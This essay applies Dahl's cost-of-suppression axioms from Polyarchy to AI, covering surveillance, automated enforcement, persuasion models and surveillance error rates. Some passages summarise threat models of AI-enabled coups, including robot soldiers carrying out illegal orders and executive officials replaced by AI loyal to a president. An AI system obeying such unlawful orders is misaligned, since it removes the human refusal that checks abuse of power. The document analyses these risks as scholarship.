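# Dahl's axioms on the costs of suppression, and whether AI undermines political pluralism

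## Dahl's axioms on tolerating or suppressing opposition

Robert Dahl (1915–2014), a political scientist at Yale University, spent much of his career studying what democracy means in practice. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl (1971) tried to explain why some governments let their opponents compete for power while others do not. Part of his explanation compares the costs to a government of suppressing its opponents with the costs of tolerating them. He expected more tolerance where the costs of suppression are high and the costs of toleration are low. Artificial intelligence may change both.

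### The question and its terms

Dahl considered a regime whose opponents cannot openly and legally form parties and compete in free and fair elections. He asked what conditions help or hinder its change into a regime where they can.

Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal system almost completely responsive to all its citizens, and thought no large country had fully reached it. He used two scales to describe real regimes. *Public contestation* is the freedom to oppose the government openly and compete with it for power. *Inclusiveness* is the share of the population that may take part in that contest. A regime can be high on one scale and low on the other. Britain had well-developed contestation by the end of the eighteenth century but a tiny electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no contestation. A *polyarchy* is a regime high on both scales. A *hegemonic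 regime* allows little or no contestation, however many people can vote. Dahl counted about two dozen inclusive polyarchies among the 140 nominally independent countries of 1969, and suspected that most regimes fell somewhere in the middle.

Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, argued that the two scales do not deserve equal weight. Britain's narrow but competitive politics gradually became a polyarchy, whereas a dictatorship with universal suffrage does not seriously resemble one. This criticism seems right, but it does not weaken the axioms, because they concern only contestation.

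*Political pluralism*, the lawful coexistence of independent groups and parties that can contest the government, overlaps heavily with contestation. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) reaffirmed a view he first published with the economist Charles Lindblom in 1953, that polyarchy needs many organizations with considerable autonomy from one another. By 1984 he defined polyarchy by seven institutions, including the freedom to form such organizations, especially opposition parties.

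### The three cost axioms

The axioms come out of a simple picture of conflict. When a regime opens up, more people and groups get a say in policy, and some of them will want things the current rulers do not. The rulers may lose their goals, and they may lose office. Their opponents have the same problem in reverse, because once in power they would have to deal with the people they had pushed out. So the sharper the conflict, the more it costs each side to tolerate the other. An opposition cannot suppress the incumbents without capturing the state, though, and by then it would be the government. Dahl therefore framed his propositions, on page 15, as propositions about governments:

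- **Axiom 1.** A government becomes more likely to tolerate an opposition "as the expected costs of toleration decrease."
- **Axiom 2.** It also becomes more likely to do so "as the expected costs of suppression increase."
- **Axiom 3.** "The more the costs of suppression exceed the costs of toleration," the better the odds of a competitive regime.

Axiom 2 is there because toleration may be expensive and suppression more expensive still, in which case a crackdown would be foolish.

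Write *S* for the expected costs of suppression and *T* for the expected costs of toleration. Axiom 3 then concerns the margin

*M* = *S* − *T*,

and the chance of a competitive regime rises with *M*. Dahl never itemized *S*, but a reasonable reading takes in everything a government expects to lose by silencing an opposition: money and manpower, public backlash, lost output, agents who turn disloyal. *T* is above all the prospect of losing office and the goals that go with it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *S* is 10 and *T* is 6, so that the margin is 4. If suppression gets cheaper and *S* drops to 7, the margin shrinks to 1 and toleration becomes less likely. But if whatever lowered *S* also lowered *T* to 3, the margin is back at 4, and the axiom gives no reason to expect any change.

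Axiom 3 does not strictly follow from the other two. Axioms 1 and 2 would also hold if the chances depended on the ratio of *S* to *T*, and that ratio can fall while the difference between them grows. Dahl gave no units for measuring *S* and *T*, and he probably did not intend the axioms to be this precise.

Expected costs are the losses that rulers foresee, which may be far from the losses they would actually suffer. A government that wrongly trusts its police has low expected costs of suppression until the police refuse an order. The axioms also concern likelihood, so one tolerant government in bad conditions does not refute them. Dahl wrote of the chances that a competitive system "will emerge, or endure," so the axioms also apply to the survival of long-established polyarchies.

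On page 48 Dahl called the basic proposition "more or less" self-evident, and it is hard to deny that governments do less of what costs them more. But if "costs" means everything a ruler might dislike, one can explain any act of toleration after the fact by supposing that suppression seemed too costly. The axioms predict something only when somebody measures the costs separately from the outcome, which Dahl did not do. In his tenth chapter he conceded that he had not weighted the conditions in his wider theory and called this a grave defect. He also declined to rank countries on those conditions because the data then available would have given misleading results.

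Dahl also described the margin in terms of security. Low costs of toleration make the government secure, since it can let its opponents compete without fearing ruin. High costs of suppression make the opposition secure, since the government would suffer badly for attacking it. Where both hold there is *mutual security*, and there he expected contestation to grow and last. His historical model was England and Sweden, where politicians first competed within a small elite whose members shared ties of family, friendship and class. By the time the vote spread, the newcomers mostly accepted the guarantees the old competitors had worked out. Repression would by then also have wrecked an arrangement that protected everyone in it. Where mass suffrage comes before such habits, as in imperial Germany, neither side can be sure that it is safe to tolerate the other, and the costs of suppression may not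 look especially high.

Guarantees can also lower *T* directly. Dahl's example was the Soviet Union after Stalin. He thought it had taken a profound step once leaders who lost internal quarrels no longer had to expect death or prison. Too many competing parties raise *T*, and he advised would-be reformers to limit the number of parties.

Later scholars have applied Axiom 3. In *Democratization by Elections?* (2009), the political scientist Staffan Lindberg argued that repeated elections can change what rulers expect suppression or toleration to cost. The change can push a country toward democracy or away from it.

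### Where the costs come from

Chapter 4 of *Polyarchy* traces the costs to the resources on each side. Under Axiom 4, toleration becomes more likely as the government's resources for suppression shrink relative to the opposition's resources. A government can therefore grow stronger in absolute terms and still lose ground to opponents who grow faster. Under Axiom 5, toleration becomes more likely as the government loses the capacity to use violence or *socioeconomic sanctions* against an opposition. The army and police carry out the violence. Socioeconomic sanctions are nonviolent means of pressure, mainly control over jobs and money, communication, and education.

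A government may lack the capacity to suppress its opponents because the means of coercion barely exist, or because they are spread among too many people for anyone to monopolize them. Dahl took eighteenth-century Britain as a case of both. It had hardly any professional forces apart from the Navy, which was of little use for policing the countryside, and the local gentry controlled the rest. The United States became a polyarchy with no standing army or national police, and with firearms spread widely among its citizens.

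Most modern states do have large, centralized armies, and in those states the amount of force explains rather little. Dahl wrote on page 50 that the deciding factor is whether soldiers believe in staying out of politics. He contrasted Chile, whose officers had traditionally stayed out, with Argentina, whose officers felt entitled to set aside election results they disliked. Two years after the book came out, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government. The coup supports his emphasis on soldiers' beliefs, but it also suggests that those beliefs can't be relied on much.

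A weaker government does not always mean more contestation. If the army or a small group of owners holds the means of coercion, it can bring down any government it opposes. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) therefore listed control of the military and police by elected officials as an essential condition for democracy, and a modern market economy as only a favorable one. He pointed to Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua, where more than two-thirds of the 47 governments between 1948 and 1982 gained power by means other than free and fair elections, most often a coup.

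Armies like these fit the axioms awkwardly, since they belong to the state but behave like an opposition. In a note on page 51 of *Polyarchy*, Dahl admitted that he treated government and opposition each as a single actor for simplicity, and that this is rarely accurate. The simplification leaves out a cost of suppression that could be large. A president who orders a crackdown needs officers and soldiers to carry it out, and they may not comply.

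Violence and socioeconomic sanctions need not lie in the same hands, either. On page 52 Dahl crossed the two and got four social orders:

| Violence | Socioeconomic sanctions | Dahl's name for the order | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed or neutralized | Dispersed or neutralized | Pluralistic | Sweden |
| Monopolized | Dispersed or neutralized | Quasi-pluralistic, with repressive violence | Spain, Portugal and Argentina around 1970 |
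| Dispersed or neutralized | Monopolized | Quasi-dominated, without repressive violence | None; seemingly rare |
| Monopolized | Monopolized | Centrally dominated | Soviet Union, East Germany |

A *pluralistic social order* suits competitive politics best. A critic who loses a job can find another employer, or another newspaper to print the criticism, and the government has no obedient force to use against the critic. In a centrally dominated order, the same leadership controls employers, newspapers and police, so the costs of suppression are low. Franco's government had a monopoly on force but not on wealth and employment, so it was stronger than a pluralistic government and weaker than a Soviet one. Dahl placed both mixed orders between the extremes without ranking them. He guessed that the quasi-dominated order is rare because an elite that dominates the economy has no reason to leave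 weapons in other hands, and can use pay and promotions to gain control of them.

Dahl thought the order a country gets depends on whether one center or many direct its economy. Private property does not decide the outcome. Germany, Italy and Japan had combined a kind of private ownership with central domination. Sweden was Dahl's model of a mixed economy that keeps its pluralism, and its public spending, including public enterprises, came to 53 percent of national product in 1959.

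### Weapons and the advanced economy

Dahl gave two accounts of how these resources shift over time. One concerns military technology. In his medieval example, few people had a horse and armor because they were expensive, and an unarmed or lightly armed peasant could do little against a mounted knight. Horses and muskets gave a handful of Spanish Conquistadores the same kind of advantage in Mexico and Peru. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century America, muskets and rifles were cheap and effective, and ordinary people owned them, which spread the capacity for force fairly evenly.

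The musket helped a small minority dominate when only that minority had it, but it held minorities in check when nearly anyone could buy one. Its effect therefore depended on price and access, not on the technology alone.

Dahl thought that even in farming societies, the distribution of land and beliefs about equality mattered as well as weapons. In what he called the traditional peasant society, all three favored a small minority, which held the land, status and weapons and used its hegemonic regime to increase its advantage. He saw limits to this spiral in mass starvation, passive resistance, sporadic uprisings, falling farm output and weakness against foreign invaders. These are costs of suppression in the broad sense, and they applied even where peasants had almost no weapons.

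The other account, on pages 76 to 79, concerns how an advanced economy affects the margin. Such an economy needs literate workers, engineers, managers, fast communications and thousands of specialized organizations. People gain knowledge, income, contacts and practice in organizing from their jobs, which they can use to bargain with the authorities. This strengthens potential opponents, so Axiom 4 applies. Dahl also thought that in the long run willing workers outperform frightened ones at every level, and that the gap is widest among technicians, executives, scientists and intellectuals. A government that rules such people by threats therefore loses output, which raises *S*.

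From this he drew a prediction about the communist states of his day. The better a hegemonic regime develops its economy, the harder it is to keep a monopoly over jobs, information and schooling. If the rulers give up that monopoly and fall back on soldiers and police, they face what Dahl called "the enormous limitations, costs, and inefficiencies of violence, coercion, and compulsion."

Dahl's figures were loosely consistent with this. All 14 countries in the richest of five groups were polyarchies, compared with 13 of the 36 in the next richest group. But he acknowledged that the Soviet Union and East Germany already had rather advanced economies and remained centrally dominated. He also noted that severe unemployment or rapid inflation had endangered polyarchies, and that affluence creates discontents of its own. He did not claim to have a causal theory that covered all the cases.

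Von der Muhll was unpersuaded, and suspected that this part of the book owed more to the needs of Dahl's general argument than to evidence. Other writers on the Soviet bloc had stressed that a richer state also gains better means to shape how people grow up, monitor information networks, build up economic and coercive resources, and buy off dissidents. The later Soviet collapse does little to settle the disagreement, because Dahl himself attributed it to internal decay and external pressures, not to economic success. The two positions are compatible, since development can add to both the opposition's resources and the government's. Under Axiom 4 the outcome depends on which grows faster, and neither man had a way to measure that.

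## How AI could change the costs of suppression and toleration

Dahl expected economic development to raise the costs of suppression, because a modern state needs skilled people who work willingly. AI could weaken that need. It could also lower the costs of monitoring, censoring and breaking up an opposition. If it does, the axioms imply that governments have less reason to tolerate their opponents.

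Nobody appears to have made this argument using Dahl's numbered axioms. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) comes closest. It discusses the costs of suppression and of tolerating democracy, but cites Dahl's *On Democracy* rather than *Polyarchy*. The link between the axioms and AI is therefore an inference from Dahl's text, and the writers on AI who support parts of it do so while making different arguments.

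### The argument and its arithmetic

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more the costs of suppression exceed the costs of toleration, the more likely a government is to tolerate its opponents (Axiom 3).
2. AI lowers the costs of suppression.
3. AI does not lower the costs of toleration by as much.
4. Therefore, other things equal, AI makes governments less likely to tolerate their opponents.

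The conclusion does not follow without the third premise, which is easy to overlook. Suppose, for example, that suppression would cost a government 100 and toleration 60.

| | Suppression (*S*) | Toleration (*T*) | Margin (*S* − *T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI halves *S* only | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| AI halves both | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Even if AI halves both costs, the margin shrinks from 40 to 20, because *S* falls by 50 and *T* by only 30. To keep the margin at 40, *T* would also have to fall by 50, to 10. If *S* fell by more than 60, *T* would have to fall below zero to keep the margin at 40, which means toleration would have to bring the government a net benefit.

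This depends on reading "exceed" as subtraction. Anyone who thinks the ratio of *S* to *T* matters instead would expect no change when AI halves both costs, because the ratio stays at 5 to 3.

Dahl wrote only about the likelihood of toleration and named no level of the margin at which governments switch to suppression, although a calculating ruler would presumably crack down once the margin fell below zero and suppression became the less costly option. His axioms imply that an opposition is less safe at 20 than at 40, and less safe again at −10, but they don't establish whether a fall from 40 to 20 would matter much in practice.

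### What AI could make cheaper

AI most clearly lowers the cost of suppression through monitoring. A secret police force needs many people to read letters and listen to calls. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian practices, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance at scale. Surveillance also supplies data for predictive policing, which makes *preventive repression* easier, where the authorities stop an opposition from organizing so they don't have to crush it after it has mobilized. In Dahl's account, this saves money and manpower. It may also reduce backlash, since arresting a few organizers at home attracts less attention than dispersing thousands of marchers.

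AI will not necessarily make suppression cheaper. Jennifer Pan, a scholar of Chinese censorship and propaganda whom Truex interviewed for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, pointed out that the models a government might use to sort information are also producing far more of it. She did not know whether sorting would end up cheaper. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can make repression cheaper, at least in the short run, but argue that prediction errors have their own costs.

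A government still needs people to make arrests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a sudden takeover, describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot badly mistreat the forces, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in an essay Truex quotes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Replacing these people with machines would remove the disloyal agents from *S*. Dahl thought soldiers' political beliefs mattered more than the amount of force a state had, but with an automated force the deciding factor would be who controls the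 machines.

Dahl counted control of communication among his socioeconomic sanctions, and in his pluralistic order a critic could always try another newspaper. Roberts told Truex that AI may be making information more centralized again. Many people now take their questions to a few models, much as they once watched a few television channels, and a government that blocks foreign models needs to control only the domestic companies. Pan described how Chinese rules require those companies to do the censoring, which moves part of the cost of suppression from the state to firms. More targeted censorship could also limit backlash, because fewer people would hear about a crackdown.

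Censorship wastes useful work, though. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to help relatives plan a trip to the Great Wall when the conversation turned to Mao Zedong, and the program deleted the whole exchange, including the ticket information. Such losses also belong in *S*. Pan said nobody knows how common they are.

In advanced economies, the cost of suppression that Dahl counted on most was the output a government loses when it rules skilled people by threats. Automation could reduce that cost, because a ruler loses less by threatening engineers and managers if AI does their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives off oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. It argues that as citizens contribute less tax and labor, a state loses less by rolling back their liberties. Strikes would also become less effective.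 Dahl's peasants had hardly any weapons but could still hurt their rulers by letting farm output fall. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might seize a state, describes a regime that responds to strikes by replacing the strikers with AI.

Governments already have the technology to monitor people more cheaply and censor more selectively. Replacing soldiers and most workers with AI is further off, and Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any then available.

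### Labor, inequality and cheaper repression

Von Knebel ranks surveillance, the focus of most public worry about AI and dictatorship, below other threats to democracy. He reviews explanations for why democracies arose and lasted, then asks which of the conditions they identify would survive large-scale automation. He concludes that the automation of labor and a possible rise in inequality threaten democracy most, while automated militaries and cheaper repression play "a contributing role."

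Where the gap between rich and poor is wide, voters are likely to demand more redistribution, so elites have more to fear from letting them vote. Economic growth historically narrowed the gap in many places, and von Knebel argues that this lowered the cost to elites of extending the vote and raised the cost of suppression. AI could reverse the process if a few people come to own most of the computing power and data. Elites would then fight redistribution harder, inequality would widen further, and the cost of tolerating democracy would rise again. Elites would also gain less from tolerating it, because they would no longer need citizens to work in factories or fight wars.

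Labor automation lowers *S* and inequality raises *T*, so both reduce the margin. In the earlier invented example, if *S* falls from 100 to 50 and *T* rises from 60 to 80, the margin falls from 40 to −30. Von Knebel's ranking is therefore compatible with the axioms, and it suggests that the largest changes in the margin may come from the economy rather than from surveillance.

The ranking may not be reliable, because it comes from a reading of the literature, with no common measure of the different threats. Von Knebel says there is no conclusive evidence yet about AI's effect on inequality, and cites a 2024 OECD report that found no effect on inequality between occupations and some reduction in inequality within them. The paper also deals mostly with why elites extended the vote, which falls under inclusiveness. Dahl's axioms are about contestation, which an elite could suppress by banning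 the opposition while keeping universal suffrage.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed revolt drove the rise of democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed help from NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. Defenders of the armed-citizen theory reply that citizens need not be able to win, as long as suppressing them would be costly. This argument resembles Dahl's Axiom 2, but the weak correlation suggests that privately owned guns add little to *S* in a modern state. If so, AI can't reduce *S* much by making those guns useless.

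### Orders that people have to carry out

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Jie (Jason) Lian, a researcher on nonviolent action at Harvard, grants that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but objects that "seeing is not enforcing." Lian argues that autocrats still rely on people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that Iran's street cameras, for example, could not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, and that the regime survived through gunfire and foreign militias. Lian expects the costs for autocrats to rise in unexpected ways.

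Forethought argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI would let one person replace them with systems loyal only to that person. If this happened, most of Lian's objection would no longer apply. Even without replacing enforcers, AI might still help a government monitor them. Roberts mentioned to Truex that a government could rely less on human informants, whose interests differ from its own, and the same tools could track whether police officers follow orders.

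Automated forces would not necessarily obey a ruler, though. Forethought expects pressure to build military AI that follows the law. In one of its scenarios, officials train robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. If the officials had put the law first, a president who wanted to arrest the opposition might have found the robots harder to use than human troops. Forethought recommends that states buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Measures like these would keep *S* high after automation.

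Lian's objection seems the stronger one for the next several years. Von Knebel also thinks drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term. A government that has automated its informants but not its riot police has lowered only part of *S*, because it still faces the risk that the riot police will abandon their posts.

### The costs of toleration

AI could also change *T*, and the direction is not obvious. One possibility is that persuasion becomes so cheap that a government no longer minds competing for votes. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models the price of persuasion. In each period an elite wants one of two policies, and which one it wants may change later. It can enact its choice only with at least half the public behind it. Getting the policy is worth *H*. Shifting public support by an amount *x* costs *c*(*x*), and large shifts cost disproportionately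 more than small ones. Looking at one period alone, the elite will pay for a shift only up to a limit Δ, defined by

*c*(Δ) = *H*.

In another example with invented values, *H* is 1 and the cost is *kx*², so Δ = √(1/*k*). When *k* is 25, Δ is 0.2. An elite whose policy has 35 percent support will then raise support by the 15 points it needs, but one with 25 percent support will not try, because it would need 25 points. If AI lowers *k* to 4, Δ rises to 0.5, and overturning practically any majority becomes worthwhile for the elite.

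Kunievsky finds that, over several periods, a lone elite never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer. A divided public is easy to tip either way, which is useful to rulers who don't know what they will want next year. When persuasion becomes easier, they divide the public faster.

The model does not include police or banned parties, so applying it to Dahl's axioms requires a further inference. A ruling party that can easily win whatever majority it needs has less to fear from open competition, which lowers *T*. It might then leave its opponents alone, which would count as toleration under Axiom 1, even though they would seldom win anything.

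The result changes when Kunievsky models two elites with opposite aims who alternate in power. While persuasion is expensive, the elite in office can push opinion so far past the halfway mark that its rival can't afford to bring it back. When persuasion becomes very cheap, the rival can reverse opinion however far it has been pushed. Incumbents then lose more by handing over office, because nothing they achieved will last, so *T* rises.

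The cost of toleration, *T*, would probably fall for a government that alone had AI that was good at persuasion, but it might rise if the government's rivals had such AI too. Either effect could be small. Pan told Truex that the persuasive effects researchers measure in experiments may not carry over to real elections, where every party uses the same tools and voters have limited attention. If von Knebel is right about inequality, it would raise *T*. Little here suggests that *T* would fall enough to offset a big fall in the cost of suppression, *S*, but nobody has measured either.

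### AI in the hands of the opposition

Axiom 4 compares the government's resources with the opposition's, so it is not enough to show that AI helps governments without considering how much it helps their opponents. Roberts told Truex that activists have used every new communication technology, from the printing press onward, for their own purposes, and expects a "cat and mouse game" over AI as well. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the assumption that AI simply favors autocracies over open societies.

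*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, proposes tools to protect people from surveillance, including phone software that scrambles faces in real time and privacy methods that make each extra personal record less useful to whoever collects it. These tools would make monitoring harder, but they may stop working when the authorities update their models, and platforms can ban them. Barez and colleagues also think authoritarian governments start with a large advantage.

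One reason to expect that advantage to grow, according to an abstract reposted on MindBlog (2025), is that AI is worth more to those who already hold useful data, and rulers can get administrative records that civil society groups cannot. The paper proves that, under this assumption, advances in AI give rulers in authoritarian and fragile democratic countries better control over civil society. The result depends mostly on the assumption, which is more plausible for some uses of AI than for others.

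In Dahl's comparison of muskets and armored knights, the effect of each weapon depended on who could afford it. A language model that anyone can download is more like the musket, since it helps a small opposition group write leaflets, translate them and get legal advice. A national camera network joined to tax and travel records is more like the horse and armor, because only a state can assemble one. Autonomous weapons could resemble either. Von Knebel notes a prediction that they will reach non-state groups within two decades, which might make governments more cautious about repression but would also arm terrorists. On monitoring, at least, Axiom 4 seems to imply less toleration.

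### Settled democracies

In a country like Sweden, prime ministers don't regularly calculate whether jailing the opposition would benefit them. Politicians believe in elections, courts would block the arrests, and most officials would find the idea absurd. The axioms might therefore explain how such countries became polyarchies but have little to do with how they remain polyarchies.

Courts and elections, however, work partly by making suppression costly. Judges can free prisoners, officials can refuse to cooperate, and voters can remove the party responsible. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that elections may matter less than the state's everyday dependence on people who pay taxes and follow rules without coercion. Costs explain the effect of beliefs less well. A politician who would never consider jailing an opponent isn't deterred by the cost, and calling that politician's conscience a "cost"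 explains very little.

AI's effect on *S* depends on which costs make it up. Suppose that in a settled democracy 80 of the 100 units come from courts, voters and uncooperative officials, and 20 from the practical work of finding and arresting people. If AI halves the cost of the practical work, *S* falls to 90 and the margin falls from 40 to 30. In a dictatorship where the courts obey the government, the practical work might be most of *S*, and the same technology would reduce *S* by a much larger share.

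AI could also reduce the 80 units. Barez and colleagues argue that democratic institutions only partly resist AI surveillance, and that legislators have learned of some secret risk-scoring systems only through leaks. Courts cannot penalize programs they don't know about. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president replaces officials throughout the executive branch with AI that puts presidential orders first. That would remove many of the people whose refusal accounts for part of the 80 units.

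### Measuring costs apart from outcomes

The axioms predict nothing about AI if one infers *S* and *T* from what governments do. If a government buys a national surveillance system and then bans the opposition, a defender of the axioms can say that the cost of suppression fell, and if it leaves the opposition alone, the defender can say that the cost of toleration fell too.

A real test would need measures of the costs that predate the outcome. Police spending and staff hours per person watched could measure the cost of monitoring. For enforcement, one could count how many people must cooperate to detain a party leader, and how often police and soldiers have refused orders. The output lost in past strikes and the share of government revenue from taxes on wages would help show how far a government depends on willing workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking labor's share of the economy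 alongside a separate share for AI. *T* is harder to measure, but one could record whether earlier leaders were prosecuted, exiled or lost property after leaving office, and how much of their policy their successors reversed.

The axioms concern the costs rulers expect, which these figures only approximate. Internal budgets and planning documents would be better evidence of those expectations, but repressive governments rarely publish them. Timing also matters, because a government may buy the cameras to carry out a crackdown it has already decided on.

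Such measures would make Axiom 3 testable. If monitoring and enforcement became much cheaper across many countries, the penalties for losing office stayed about the same, and governments still tolerated their opponents as often as before, that would count against the axiom.

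## What formal models of surveillance and repression show

Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, used game theory to show that when a technology helps both a government and its opponents, the two effects need not cancel out. The paper covers digital technology in general, with automated facial recognition as one example.

### When both sides get better technology

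The model has two players, an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government chooses an amount *r* of preventive repression, and the opposition chooses an amount *p* of effort to organize strikes, protests and riots. They choose at the same time, each without seeing the other's choice.

The government stops the opposition from organizing with probability *S*(*r*). (This is a probability, not the cost *S* in Dahl's margin.) If the opposition organizes anyway, it brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*). Overall, then, the government falls with probability

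[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

Each side values holding power at 1 and being out of power at 0. Effort lowers each side's payoff, but a higher level of technology, *t*, makes each extra unit of effort lower it by less.

Extra repression helps the government only where the opposition would otherwise have won, so it is worth more when the opposition is working hard. The government therefore answers more dissent with more repression. In game theory terms, dissent and repression are *strategic complements* for the government. But organizing achieves nothing if the police break up the group first, so heavier repression makes organizing less worthwhile. This makes dissent and repression *strategic substitutes* for the opposition.

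Better technology leads the government to repress more, both because it lowers the cost of repression and because an opposition that can organize more easily is a bigger threat. Dragu and Lupu prove that repression always rises with the level of technology, *t*, and so does the probability that the opposition never gets organized. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, and it falls when the extra repression reduces the value of organizing by more than the technology reduces the cost.

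In their worked example, *S*(*r*) = *r*, *G*(*p*) = *p*, and the two efforts cost *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government's best choice is then *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving these together gives

*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

| Technology (*t*) | Repression (*r*), also the chance of stopping the opposition early | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance that the government falls |
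|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 1% |

The government is in the most danger when *t* is about 0.58. Dragu and Lupu describe this as the point beyond which the opposition cuts its effort, but in their example effort keeps rising until *t* reaches 1. As *t* rises from 0.58 to 1, the opposition works harder but wins less often.

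As *t* goes from 0.5 to 1, an organized movement's chance of success rises from 40 to 50 percent, but fewer movements get organized, so the overall chance that the government falls drops from 32 to 25 percent. Someone who studies only organized movements could wrongly conclude that the technology helps the opposition.

Dragu and Lupu also solved versions in which technology helps only one side. Their formulas give these results when *t* rises from 1 to 2:

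| Who gets the better technology | Repression | Opposition effort | Chance that the government falls | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (*t* stays at 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.63 |
| Both sides | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% | 0.76 |
| Opposition only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.56 |
| Government only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 11% | 0.78 |

Repression rises in every version, even when only the opposition benefits. A government would want to block a technology that benefits only the opposition, because it lowers the government's payoff. The government is less likely to lose power when both sides benefit (8 percent) than when it alone does (11 percent), because a more capable opposition provokes so much more repression. It still prefers to have the technology to itself, since it then spends less on repression. Dragu and Lupu infer that governments able to choose technologies are more likely to stay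 in power, but their own example does not quite support this.

The opposition-only result also conflicts with a simple reading of Dahl's Axiom 4, under which a government grows more tolerant as its opponents gain resources relative to its own. In the model, the government grows more repressive because a stronger opposition is more likely to take everything from it, and the government has no peaceful alternative.

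The model's main limitation as a test of Dahl is that its government is authoritarian from the start. The government can choose how much to repress, but it cannot legalize the opposition and compete with it for votes, so the model does not explain why a regime would become competitive or stay that way.

One can add the missing option by supposing that the government could hold fair elections with an even chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.4, toleration is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. When both sides use technology at level 1, repression is worth 0.63, so the government tolerates its opponents. At level 2, repression is worth 0.76, so the government represses them. If losing safely were worth 0.6, toleration would be worth 0.8 and the government would choose it at either level. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a higher payoff from repression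 could end toleration and how guarantees for the losers could preserve it.

Dragu and Lupu's results depend on technical conditions, such as diminishing returns to effort. They hold when the government moves first, provided the opposition sees its move only imperfectly. A more questionable assumption is that repression never creates opponents. If wrongful arrests made people angry enough to join the opposition, extra repression could make organizing easier, and the proof would no longer hold.

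### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction errors limit what AI can do for autocrats, and wrongful arrests are central to their argument. A system that scores people by risk needs a cutoff, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people. They call this the autocrat's *calibration dilemma* and argue that better AI can shift the trade-off but not remove it.

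Their first reason is that dissidents are rare. Suppose a government scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is right about 99 percent of the people in each group. It catches about 10 threats. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The picture changes a good deal if the system still catches 99 percent of threats but makes fewer false alarms:

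| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." But the arithmetic depends on the false-alarm rate as well as on how rare dissidents are, and more processing power may lower that rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent, the police would have about twenty people to look into. Moving the cutoff of any one system still exchanges one kind of error for the other, but a better system can reduce both until the choice hardly matters politically.

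Police in London already report error rates this low for a different task, live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police gave a false-alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or three per million, across more than three million faces. In a later statement, the force counted 12 false alerts in a year and said that officers review every alert before acting. Errors may not fall evenly, which matters for resentment. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that eight of ten false alerts involved black people, although the force stressed that the sample was small.

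These systems compare faces with a list of people the police already want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this well but say that identifying unknown future troublemakers is a different kind of problem. They are right, because the police can check a face match at once but not whether someone will organize a protest next year. No comparable error rate for predicting dissent has been found.

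But an opposition that competes openly for power has publicly known leaders, so a government that wants to harass them does not have to find ten unknown people in a million. The calibration dilemma therefore protects secret organizers better than it protects opposition parties, which are the main subject of Dahl's axioms. It may still help the parties indirectly, since they need local activists whom the authorities do not yet know.

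When targets are rare, a search can also be poor value even if it produces few false alarms. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests.

How much a false alarm harms the government depends on what the government does next. A wrongful arrest takes up police time and angers a family and perhaps a neighborhood. If a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people, that person may never find out. Suppose throttling an innocent account does the government a thousandth as much harm as arresting an innocent person. Then throttling 10,000 innocent accounts does it as much harm as ten wrongful arrests, and even the 99 percent system looks tolerable.

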